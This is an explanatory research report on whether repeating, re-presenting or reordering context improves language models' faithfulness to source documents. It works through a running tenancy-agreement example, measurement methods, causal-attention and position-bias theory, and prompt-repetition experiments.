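# Does repeating or re-presenting context make language models more faithful to their sources?

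## Faithfulness to a source, and the ways to show a text again

Many people now use language models to answer questions from documents such as contracts, medical guidelines or search results, but the answers do not always match the documents. A model may overlook a clause, misread it, or add a detail that isn't in the document. One simple remedy is to show the model the text again: repeat the whole request, bring back the relevant passage, or move that passage to where the model uses it better. Most researchers who tested this remedy counted correct answers. Far fewer checked whether the answers were faithful to the supplied text, and correctness and faithfulness do not necessarily improve together.

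### Where an answer can come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Its context is everything it receives for one answer: the instructions, documents, question and any earlier turns of the conversation. Most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the order of a context matters as well as its content.

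A model also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. The gaps in this memory include events that happened after training and facts that seldom came up in the training text, as *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) notes. The usual fix is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the context before the model answers. The model can still draw on its memory when it has these passages, so a reader often cannot tell which of the two an answer came from.

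Suppose a tenant uploads a tenancy agreement and asks a model how much notice to give before moving out. Clause 14 requires sixty days, but thirty is usual in that city and appeared far more often in the model's training text. Whether the model answers "sixty days" or "thirty days" therefore shows whether it relied on the agreement or on its training. If clause 14 had required thirty days, the model would have given the same answer either way, and the answer would not show which it had relied on.

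### Faithful is not the same as accurate

Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer matches the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, wherever the model got them. For the tenant's question the two normally coincide, because the agreement sets the notice period. But if a local law caps a tenant's notice at thirty days and overrides the clause, "sixty days" is still the faithful answer even though the correct one is now "thirty days".

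The distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for anything the article did not support. One system's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were correct, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. The disagreement mattered little in practice for the systems of 2020, because over 90% of the material they added from outside the article was wrong. Current models are right from memory much more often, which makes their unfaithful answers harder to spot and easier to excuse.

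Models also rank differently on the two qualities, so a model's general knowledge is a poor guide to how closely it will follow a document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored fifteen models of that year on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document and, separately, on factual questions with no document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on the documents (69.9% and 69.0%) but very differently on the factual questions (30.7% and 76.4%). OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the factual questions and only 36.2% on the documents.

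### How researchers measure faithfulness

Es and colleagues define the best-known automatic score as the number of claims in an answer that the source supports, divided by the total number of claims. A language model both splits the answer into claims and checks them. Suppose the tenant reads: "You must give sixty days' notice, in writing, to the letting agent. Rent is payable until the last day, and your deposit comes back within fourteen days." The agreement supports four of these five claims and contains nothing about fourteen days, so the score is 0.8. An answer that got the deposit right and the notice period wrong would also score 0.8, though that mistake would cost the tenant an extra month's rent.

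The score also does not measure what an answer leaves out. An answer that says only "The agreement contains a notice clause" makes one fully supported claim and earns a perfect 1. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured the problem on Formula 1 timing data, where one can list every fact that a good explanation of a race decision should cover. On the Portuguese prompts, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts, the least of any commercial model tested. Its lead in supported claims was tiny, and on the English prompts it covered more than its rivals did, so this pattern is not a fixed trait of grok-4.3. Still, ranking by supported claims alone would have put the least complete commercial model first. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by having judge models disqualify answers that dodge the request.

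The judge models are another weak point. Es and colleagues report that their score agreed with human annotators in 95% of comparisons, but each comparison was between an answer written with the source page and one written without it, which makes the task about as easy as it can be. On a harder set of 320 human-rated answers, the judges that Cheng and colleagues chose were much better at recognising grounded answers than at catching ungrounded ones. More seriously for this report, document order also affects the judges' ratings. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, changed only the order of the documents given to a GPT-4o judge, and its agreement with human raters shifted by up to 7.8 percentage points. Anyone who reorders documents and then scores the answers with such a judge is therefore partly measuring how the order affects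 the judge.

A more direct method is to give the model a document that contradicts its parametric memory and see which one the answer follows. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) let models choose between the answer from memory, the answer from the document, and "uncertain". They also measured how firm each memory was by asking the question in seven wordings and checking whether the answers agreed. The firmer the memory, the less likely models were to follow the document. GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept to its memory on almost half of one set of commonly asked questions.

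Later models appear to follow a supplied text far more often, at least in the simplest set-up. When a single false sentence came before the question in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models gave their own answers before seeing the false sentence. A rate for "following the document" therefore means little without a description of the set-up. A single assertive sentence is also much easier to follow than one clause in a thirty-page agreement.

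A stricter variant is to edit a real document, for example by changing sixty to ninety in clause 14 and adjusting every other mention, then ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, did this with scientific papers, before and after training a small model on feedback from a larger one. After training, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but fell from 44.5% to 39.2% on the edited ones. Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original, the share where it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass, and testing accuracy only on unedited papers would have missed it. The method requires a document that conflicts with what the model learned, and most documents that people upload don't.

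Planting a fact that a model can't have learned in training ensures that a correct answer comes from the context rather than parametric memory. In a test described in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the experimenter hides a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in the text of old books, then asks the model for the passphrase. In the tenancy agreement, the planted fact might be a door code in clause 22. But a door code stands out from the surrounding text, and *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) even defines the planted string as clearly irrelevant to the text around it. *VTCBench* (2025) argues that plain recall doesn't adequately test understanding. In harder variants, the question uses words that don't appear in the planted sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) goes further and requires the model to cite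 the planted line as evidence. Even so, finding a door code shows that the model can find a clause, but it doesn't show whether the model will prefer a clause to habit, because the model has no habit about door codes.

A reader can follow a citation, but a citation can be correct even when the model didn't use the cited document to produce its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory, then cites whichever retrieved document mentions Berlin. In the tenancy case, a model might answer "thirty days" from memory and cite clause 9, which gives the landlord thirty days to make repairs.

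Wallat and colleagues tested for this by copying a few words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they pasted four words about Heath Ledger into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead of the article on Ledger, which was still in the context. Roughly one citation in seven moved this way on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and about one in thirty-five on web pages. Wallat and colleagues report a much higher rate, up to 57%, but the two rates are not comparable because they used another model and counted only cases where the copied words reappeared in the new answer. Both tests concern what caused the citation. This is a narrower matter than faithfulness as defined above, which depends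 only on whether the answer and source match.

The last measure applies when the source lacks the answer. If the agreement never mentions pets, a faithful reply to "May I keep a dog?" is that the agreement does not cover it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed every passage containing the answer from a search index and let models search it. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in at most 2% of cases. In about 41% it answered correctly from memory, which would raise an accuracy score even though a faithfulness score would mark all those answers as unsupported. Nobody had told the models to stay within the passages, so they were not clearly disobeying an instruction. When told to answer "unknown" if evidence was missing, Opus 5.5 still declined only about a fifth of the time.

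A model that always declines to answer would score perfectly on a test that only counts refusals. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it, so that it can measure needless refusals and unfounded answers separately.

### Faithful to which source?

All these measures assume it is clear which text is the source. Suppose the tenant also uploads a letter from the letting agent that gives the notice period as thirty days. The answer "sixty days" is now faithful to the agreement but not to the letter. An answer faithful to the whole collection has to report both figures and the fact that they disagree.

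Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" both for this case and for a clash between a document and parametric memory, and they score this case in different ways. Wan and colleagues recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the best score. Under that rule "thirty days" passes because the letter supports it, and the summary isn't penalized for leaving out the agreement. The same answer fails on the FaithEval benchmark because, as *Thomson* (2026) describes it, the model must flag the contradiction and may not pick a side. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that contradictory documents can be insufficient, in which case the model should ideally decline to answer or ask for more information. The tenant can remove the ambiguity by asking what the agreement requires, but most benchmark questions don't name their source so plainly.

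### The ways to show a text again

Re-presentation means showing a model text that it has already been given in the same context, whether verbatim, in part or reworded. Suppose the ordinary prompt is the agreement followed by the question. The variants then look like this:

- Full repetition gives the entire prompt twice in a row: agreement, question, agreement, question.
- Repeating only the question puts it on both sides of the document: question, agreement, question. This adds a dozen words where full repetition adds thirty pages.
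- Bringing back an excerpt leaves the prompt as it was and adds clause 14 once more at the end. Somebody, or some search program, has to pick the right clause first.
- Paraphrasing adds the clause in other words, for instance "a tenant who wants to leave must tell the landlord sixty days ahead". A careless paraphrase changes the source. "Two months" is not always sixty days.
- Reordering moves clause 14 from the middle of the agreement to the end, next to the question, and adds nothing. Strictly speaking this is no re-presentation, since the model still gets each clause only once. It targets position bias, a change in performance caused by where information stands and not by what it says.
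- Restating hands the copying to the model, which first writes out the clause it needs and then answers. If it writes "thirty days" at that point, the error becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

These interventions differ in who chooses the text. Repeating the full text requires no judgement about what matters, while the usefulness of an excerpt depends on choosing the right passage. For example, a tenant who is shown clause 9 instead of clause 14 will be reading about the wrong thirty-day period.

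### Running a prompt several times is something else

The word "repetition" also refers to a different technique. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, use "prompt repetition" to mean sending the same prompt several times, each time in a fresh context, and having a judge model pick out a correct answer. The model never sees the source text twice in one context.

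If each run is correct with probability *p* and the runs are independent, all *N* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that correctly answers "sixty days" 60% of the time will be wrong in all three runs with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. At least one of the three answers is therefore likely to be correct, but picking one at random is still right only 60% of the time, so any improvement depends on the judge that selects among them. Suppose the judge accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, which is the error rate used in Rautenberg and Schippkus's simulations. A randomly chosen accepted answer is then wrong about 18% of the time, down from 40%.

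Repeated sampling draws more answers without changing *p*, whereas re-presentation tries to raise *p* by changing the model's input. The difference matters most when the model has a strong habit. If it answers "thirty days" every time, *p* is zero and more runs will only produce more wrong answers, but showing it clause 14 again might raise *p*.

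## Theory: what a second reading and a new order change inside a model

Repeating a passage gives a model no new information, so any benefit must come from how the model processes text. Causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and a token's position affects how much it influences the answer. Repetition and reordering change both the earlier text available to a token and the token's position, so theory can suggest when each method should help and which experiments would reveal why.

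### Four words, read once and read twice

In this example, a model is given the house rule "Pets allowed except dogs", and each word counts as one token. For each token, the model computes a representation, a long list of numbers that stands for the token in its context. Under causal attention, this representation can draw only on the token itself and the tokens before it. The representation of "dogs" can therefore draw on the whole rule, but the representation of "allowed" cannot reflect the exception, which comes later.

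Now suppose the prompt contains the rule twice:

| Position | Token | Positions it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pets | 1 |
| 2 | allowed | 1–2 |
| 3 | except | 1–3 |
| 4 | dogs | 1–4 |
| 5 | Pets | 1–5 |
| 6 | allowed | 1–6 |
| 7 | except | 1–7 |
| 8 | dogs | 1–8 |

The first four rows are the same as before. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the first copy has exactly the representations it would have had alone. In the second copy, even the first word, "Pets", can attend to the whole rule, and "allowed" at position 6 can use "except dogs" at positions 3 and 4.

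The answer comes after the prompt, so the model can attend to every word of the rule while answering, even with only one copy. But it computed its representation of "allowed" before it reached the exception, so it has to combine the permission and the exception at some later token. With two copies, it may already have combined them at the second "allowed". A capable model may do well enough without this help, and we can't tell how often from causal attention alone.

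The position of the question matters for the same reason. If the agreement comes first, the model processes clause 14 before it reads the question. Putting the question first removes that limit and takes only a dozen tokens, but it doesn't let the model use a later clause when processing an earlier one. If clause 28 amends clause 3, the model's representation of clause 3 can reflect the amendment only if the prompt repeats clause 3 after clause 28 or puts clause 28 first.

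Repeating the full context takes much more computation than repeating only the question. A context of *L* tokens contains *L*(*L* + 1)/2 pairs in which one token can draw on another (or on itself). Doubling the length from four tokens to eight raises the number of pairs from 10 to 36, and the increase from doubling approaches a factor of four as the text gets longer. Timings in *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) show the same growth. A widely used fast implementation of attention took 26.6 milliseconds to process a batch of sixteen prompts of 16,384 tokens, and 107.8 milliseconds when the prompts were twice as long. The other parts of a model handle each token separately, so their work only doubles. Reading the doubled prompt therefore takes between two and four times as much computation in total.

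### A test on sentence representations

The table shows what information is available to the second copy. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a trained model uses it. They worked with embeddings, which are representations of whole sentences. Search programs use embeddings to find texts with similar meanings, and a common way to make one is to average the representations of a sentence's tokens.

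Springer and colleagues use three sentences to illustrate a problem with causal attention. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" is closer in meaning to "Summer is her favorite but not the temp" than to "She loves summer for the warm evenings", but it shares its first three words with the latter. Because causal attention prevents words from drawing on later ones, those three words have identical representations in both sentences. Including them when averaging the word representations makes the two sentences look more alike than they are.

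The remedy was to give the model each sentence twice, with an instruction to rewrite it, and to average only over the second copy. To check that the second copy contained information from later in the sentence, the researchers used sentences with identical first halves and different second halves, and compared only the first halves from the second copy. These were usually closer to each other when the full sentences matched in meaning. Since the compared words were the same, the difference must have come from the second halves. This is the clearest evidence that a model can use a second copy in the way the table allows.

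Repetition helped less after the model had further training. It raised the average score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 45.88 to 55.07 across tasks such as search, clustering and rating similarity. After the researchers trained both versions on the same embedding data, the average was 63.98 without repetition and 64.68 with it. The gain was also less uniform than the paper's text suggests. LLaMA-2 7B improved on average, but its search score fell from 18.63 to 16.12.

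Two comparisons complicate this explanation. Asking Mistral-7B to summarise each sentence in one word, and taking the last token's representation, scored 54.96 without repetition. This almost matched the score with two copies, although the method was more sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. Springer and colleagues also removed the causal restriction, so that early words could draw on later ones directly, and then trained the model. This scored 64.23, below the 64.68 for repetition. If access to later words were the whole explanation, removing the restriction should have worked at least as well. Mistral-7B had learned under the restriction, however, and may have needed more training to adapt. Springer and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the gain that remains after training.

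None of these scores measures the accuracy of answers, let alone their faithfulness. They measure how well lists of numbers capture similarity in meaning.

### Models that must choose what to remember

The models discussed so far are Transformers, which keep the representations of all earlier tokens available. Recurrent language models such as Mamba instead compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This makes them faster on long texts but forces them to discard information, often before later text shows what will be needed.

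Arora and colleagues give the example of a model that has to use a long article about Galileo to answer when he moved to Florence. If the question comes first, the model needs to keep only one fact, but if the article comes first, it would have to keep every fact, because any of them might matter.

They made this precise with a puzzle in which a model must name the number that two lists share. Suppose the first list is 7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9 and the second is 8, 1, 5, 6. A model that reads the lists once has to store all seven numbers of the first list before it sees any of the second. If the short list came first, it would have to store only four. If the model reads both lists twice, it can store only the short list on the first reading and check the long list against it on the second. The memory required then grows with the length of the shorter list instead of the longer one, whichever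 list comes first. In the tenant's case, the long list corresponds to the agreement and the short one to the question.

Arora and colleagues proved that a slight variant of an existing recurrent model can achieve this saving. They also proved that for some other designs, built on a type of filter called a gated convolution, the memory required keeps growing with the full length of the text even after a second reading.

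The experiments that followed compared ordinary prompts with repeated ones on six sets of questions about documents. Repetition raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 percentage points. The abstract describes the sixteen models as recurrent, but the results show that two of them are Transformers. Those two gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, nearly as much as the others, even though Transformers have no fixed-size memory to run out of. Limited memory therefore cannot fully explain the gains.

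The prompts offer another possible explanation. In the examples printed for web pages, medical-device reports and Wikipedia questions, the repeated version also puts the question or topic before the first copy, while the ordinary version doesn't. According to the paper's theory, that change alone should help. The 11 points therefore reflect both repetition and an early question, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

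The score was the share of outputs that contained the correct answer, which measures accuracy, not faithfulness. Still, the differences between tasks suggest that a second reading helps more when the model has to get the answer from the text. All sixteen models improved on five of the six tasks, but six of them got worse on the sixth, TriviaQA. Models can probably answer many of TriviaQA's quiz questions from what they learned in training, so a second reading adds less. By contrast, a model is unlikely to have memorised the applicant's name in a particular medical-device report, and on those reports the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba's score rose from 54.3% to 66.6%.

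These models had no training in following instructions, and they sometimes copied out the document instead of answering. Repetition also made this error more common on one set of Wikipedia questions, where it rose from 5.5% to 32.9% of the same Mamba model's outputs. The model's accuracy still went up because irrelevant answers fell by even more. On the web pages and the medical-device reports, the copying error became slightly rarer.

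A recurrent model's processing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so repeating the text only doubles it. In the timings above, one recurrent model processed a doubled prompt in 9.0 milliseconds, while attention took 107.8 milliseconds to process a single copy.

Training can reduce the need for a second reading. Arora and colleagues built a recurrent model that reads the prompt without the causal restriction, and it came close to a Transformer of the same size. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) instead copies some sentences in the training text to later points in the same context, so the user's prompt needs no second copy after training. Training only on copying improved retrieval but made the models worse at ordinary text, so the experimenters mixed a limited share of repeated sentences into normal data.

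### Is position bias built in?

A second copy also has a different position in the context from the first. This matters because of position bias, especially the form known as "lost in the middle", in which a model uses information in the middle of a long context least well. To predict how repetition and reordering will affect this bias, we need to know what causes it.

One explanation is that the architecture produces the effect before any training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) starts with a network whose weights are random. This network has not learned to favor any earlier token over another, so each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it.

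In a single layer of attention, "dogs" draws a quarter of its content from each word. In a second layer it again draws a quarter from each position, but those positions now contain mixtures. "Pets" makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share is therefore ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or 52%, while only 6% comes from "dogs". Early words gain share because they are part of every later mixture, and each further layer increases their advantage.

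Real Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation past the attention step and add it to the result. If this direct path and attention each have half the weight, "dogs" keeps much more of itself and the shares form a U:

| Network with random weights | Pets | allowed | except | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
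| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| The same, rule given twice (both copies added) | 23% | 19% | 17% | 41% |

Chowdhury derives a formula for how much influence each token has in a long text. With *H* layers of attention and no residual connections, a token at relative position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, has influence (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!. With one layer, influence is the same at every position, but with more layers it rises steeply towards the start and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at the last token.

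The formula matched measurements on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, before any training. Removing the model's positional encoding, the mechanism that marks the order of tokens, made almost no difference. The valley remained after training, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from roughly 100 to 1 to roughly 1,000 to 1.

The derivation leaves out several parts of a real network and assumes even attention, which holds only before training. More importantly, "influence" here means how strongly a small change to a token would affect the final representation. Chowdhury states that this does not measure retrieval accuracy and that training might overcome the bias.

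Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In their theory, causal attention shifts influence towards the start of the input, while residual connections and any positional encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The theory assumes that, averaged over many texts, the later a token is, the later the positions it attends to. This held almost exactly in the models they examined.

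The earlier paper *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analysed causal attention and positional encoding, but its central result left out residual connections. That result predicted that in a very deep network all influence would collapse onto the first token, which doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much weight each layer gives to attention and to the residual path, and used those weights in their predictions. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average gap between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match.

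Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the strength of attention relative to the residual path in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction in which influence moved in all 24 comparisons. This result supports the theory more strongly than a matching curve does, because a curve can match for the wrong reason. But most of this work used passages of only 256 tokens, less than a page of text. The researchers leave the link between influence and retrieval failures for future work.

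*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026), which is part of this line of theory, shows that neither causal attention nor residual connections force the U-shape on their own. In its simulations, adjustments that should have evened out influence didn't always reduce the dip in the middle.

### Or does it come from training?

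In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose instead that models adapt to what their training text requires. Some text requires recall from anywhere in the context, while other text mostly requires recall of what came just before. The U-shape would then be a reasonable response to a mixture of the two.

To test this, they trained three models from scratch on lists of 64 words, using tasks from research on human memory. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models tended to begin with the first words. When the task was to recall only the last few words (up to seven), they did best on the most recent ones. Training on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in two versions of GPT-2. Llama-3.2 1B, a newer design, still recalled nearly everything, though it now began from either end of the list.

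In the same study, a recurrent network trained to recall the whole list also favoured early words, but T5, whose input tokens can draw on each other in both directions, did not. The preference therefore seems to need both a task that covers the whole list and processing that runs in one direction. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers in which the first token attracts most of the attention. This removed the advantage of early words and hurt recall of the whole list, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few words.

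The two explanations overlap on the advantage of the beginning but differ on the end and on how fixed the dip in the middle is. In the architectural theories, the advantage of the end comes largely from residual connections, while Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the demands of training. When the word-list task required the whole list, all three models recalled it almost perfectly, including the middle, despite having both causal attention and residual connections. This result matters more here than the U-shape because it suggests that lower influence in the middle doesn't have to mean lower accuracy there. The main reservation is scale, since a list of 64 unrelated words is much shorter than a thirty-page agreement. Also, nobody has shown that training on ordinary text involves the same mix of demands as these tasks.

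Measurements inside trained models don't settle whether positional bias is built in or learned. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next word. Scrambling the words left the pattern almost unchanged, so it doesn't depend on what the text means. But a bias learned in training could be just as insensitive to meaning as a built-in one.

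Rahimi and colleagues also found that the emphasis on recent words grew from layer to layer while the emphasis on early words weakened. This conflicts less than it seems to with the architectural prediction that depth favours the beginning, because they measured which positions hold the useful information at each layer. By the last layer, that information has to be at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, even if it originally came from the first word.

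### What the explanations predict for repetition and reordering

None of these studies of position bias tested repetition, but their explanations can be applied to it. Doubling the prompt puts a clause from the middle of the agreement at one quarter and three quarters of the way through. If architecture alone set the influence of each position, whether this helps would depend on the depth of the network. In the two-layer example, giving the rule twice barely changes the shares, as the last row of the table shows. In a deeper network early positions gain more, so the first copy would benefit from being nearer the start.

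For reordering, the architectural explanation predicts that a passage has more influence at the very beginning of the context in any Transformer with causal attention. At the end, an untrained network gives extra influence only to the final token, which usually belongs to the question. Chowdhury found that training spreads this extra influence over roughly the last tenth of the context. So even under the architectural explanation, moving clause 14 next to the question helps mainly because of something the model learned.

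If training demands are the main cause, the benefit of moving a passage should vary from model to model. A model trained to retrieve from any position should gain little, while one trained mostly on tasks that need recent text should gain from having the passage at the end, whether as the only copy or a second one. Neither kind of training removes the causal restriction. Even a model with no position bias could gain from full repetition, because only the second copy of an early clause can draw on later clauses.

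Separating the effects of architecture and training requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Salvatore and colleagues did this both ways on a small scale. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) applies the idea to search models, training eight models with different architectures on data in which the experimenters control the position of the relevant information. Before this training, models that read in both directions are slightly biased towards the beginning of a text, while causal models are biased towards the end. If training can reverse these biases in line with the data, no single feature of the architecture can be responsible for them. A result for search models might not hold for models that write answers, but the same design would work for them.

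To find out why repetition helps when it does, the tenant could ask the same question with the whole prompt repeated, with clause 14 moved to the end, and with the question placed before the agreement. If moving the clause produces the whole gain, position explains it. If placing the question first does, the gain comes mainly from having the question in context while the model processes the agreement. A further gain from full repetition would suggest that it also helps for clauses in the second copy to draw on the whole agreement. A fourth prompt, padded with irrelevant text to the length of the repeated one, would test whether length alone changes the result.

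### Access is not preference

All this evidence concerns whether information can reach a token and how strongly it affects what the model computes there. Faithfulness also depends on what the model does when that information conflicts with what it learned in training. Even if a second copy of clause 14 gives the model a perfect representation of "sixty days" in light of the question, the model may still answer "thirty days" because that was the usual figure in its training text. The theory of causal attention, fixed-size memory and position bias doesn't predict which answer it will give.

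The tests by Jeripity Venkata described earlier show that a model's preference can change even when its access to the text does not. Models followed a false sentence less often when they had first given their own answer, although causal attention let the final answer draw on the whole sentence in both cases.

Influence scores have the same limitation. A clause can influence an answer that disagrees with it, for instance if "sixty days" prompts the model to add that thirty is more common and to recommend thirty. To test whether a second reading makes answers more faithful, researchers have to use a document that conflicts with what the model remembers and count how often the answer follows the document with one copy and with two.

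## Experiments that repeat the whole prompt or the question

Researchers test repetition directly by asking a model the same questions with one copy of the prompt and then with two, and comparing the number of correct answers. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) did this with seven widely used models in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* and found gains on most tests and no significant losses. Researchers who repeated only the question disagree about whether it helps. Many of the questions in these tests came with no source, so a gain in correct answers is not always evidence of greater faithfulness.

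### Seventy comparisons of one copy with two

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues at Google tested seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and DeepSeek V3. They told the models to answer without reasoning first. Five of the seven benchmarks were public: ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers wrote the other two themselves. They ran the three public multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question before the answer options and once with the options first, which made ten tests per model and seventy comparisons in all.

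Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. The researchers counted wins and losses with McNemar's test, which ignores questions the model got right with both prompts or wrong with both, and checks whether the rest favour one prompt by more than chance would explain. They used a threshold of *p* < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Even so, if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 comparisons would show a difference by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses.

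Leviathan and colleagues report their largest gain on NameIndex, a task in which the model reads a list of 50 names and gives the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% with one copy of the prompt to 97.33% with two. In MiddleMatch, the other task they created, the model reads a list of 40 names or numbers with many repeats and finds the one between two given neighbours. All seven models improved strongly on both tasks, but the researchers had designed the tasks to show what repetition can do. Excluding these 14 comparisons, repetition still won at least 33 of 56, so the benefit extends to ordinary benchmarks.

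On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as expected with causal attention. The tenant's prompt has a similar order if the agreement comes before the question, but none of these benchmarks included a document like that.

A third copy made little difference on most tasks, but on NameIndex and MiddleMatch it often raised scores well above the scores with two copies. The answers did not get longer, and response times rose only for the Claude models on very long prompts.

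### Is the extra length enough?

Repeating a prompt adds tokens, which give a model more computation before it answers. To test whether this explained the gains, Leviathan and colleagues padded single prompts with periods to the length of the doubled ones and told the models to ignore the periods. The padding did not improve accuracy, so the content of the second copy must matter, at least for these models. The test can't show whether the second copy helps because it comes later or because its tokens can attend to the whole first copy.

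Empty padding sometimes helps, however. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text, placing a plain white image between two copies of the question. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, this raised the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points over repeating the question alone, and by 1.1 points over repeating the real image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained only 0.1 points from the white image. Some models can apparently use blank positions to store information about the real image and question, so even if a padding control made of periods doesn't help one model, other filler might help another.

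### Repeating only the question

In 2023, two years before Leviathan and colleagues' study, Xu, Tao and colleagues tested a prompt that gives the question, then the words "Read the question again:", then the question once more (*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They used 14 sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. On davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that time, re-reading raised accuracy by an average of 3.81 points in arithmetic, 2.51 in common sense and 1.85 in symbolic problems. When they also asked the model to think step by step, re-reading raised accuracy by 2.22, 1.23 and 5.25 points, respectively. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, improved in 71% of the experiments. Performance peaked at two or three readings and then declined.

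Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no benefit from repeating the question. They took 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets: SQuAD and HotPotQA, both built on Wikipedia articles, and Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages. They gave the document once, followed by the question one, three or five times. They also ran the questions without any document. Across five models and all their prompt formats, the number of copies made no significant difference (*p* = 0.70). Rewording the question did not help either. With five versions of the question, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 73% to 69%.

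Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both groups tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini. Their results on that model are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Re-reading scored higher in 21 of the 26 comparisons that Xu and colleagues ran on it, but the median change was only about half a point. The exception was a set of date puzzles, such as working out today's date from yesterday's, where accuracy rose by 8.67 points both with and without an instruction to think step by step.

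A single comparison of 500 questions is too small to reveal a half-point gain, so the averages in Shaier and colleagues' data are more informative. With a document placed before the question, accuracy across the fifteen combinations of model and dataset averaged 73.7% with one copy of the question, 73.8% with three and 73.5% with five. A consistent gain of even one point therefore looks unlikely. Without a document, accuracy rose slightly, from 39.6% to 40.5%, mostly because of the smaller models.

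The remaining disagreement is most likely because the two groups repeated different things and called both "the question." A GSM8K question contains every fact needed for the answer. One, for example, gives what Josh paid for a house, what he spent on repairs and how much its value rose, then asks for his profit. Repeating the question therefore repeats the whole source. In the reading-comprehension datasets, the facts are in the document, which appeared only once. Shaier and colleagues repeated only a single sentence, such as "When is the next Deadpool movie being released?" That sentence came after the document, so the model could already use all the facts when it processed the first copy. In the tenant's case, this would be like pasting the agreement once and then asking about the notice period five times.

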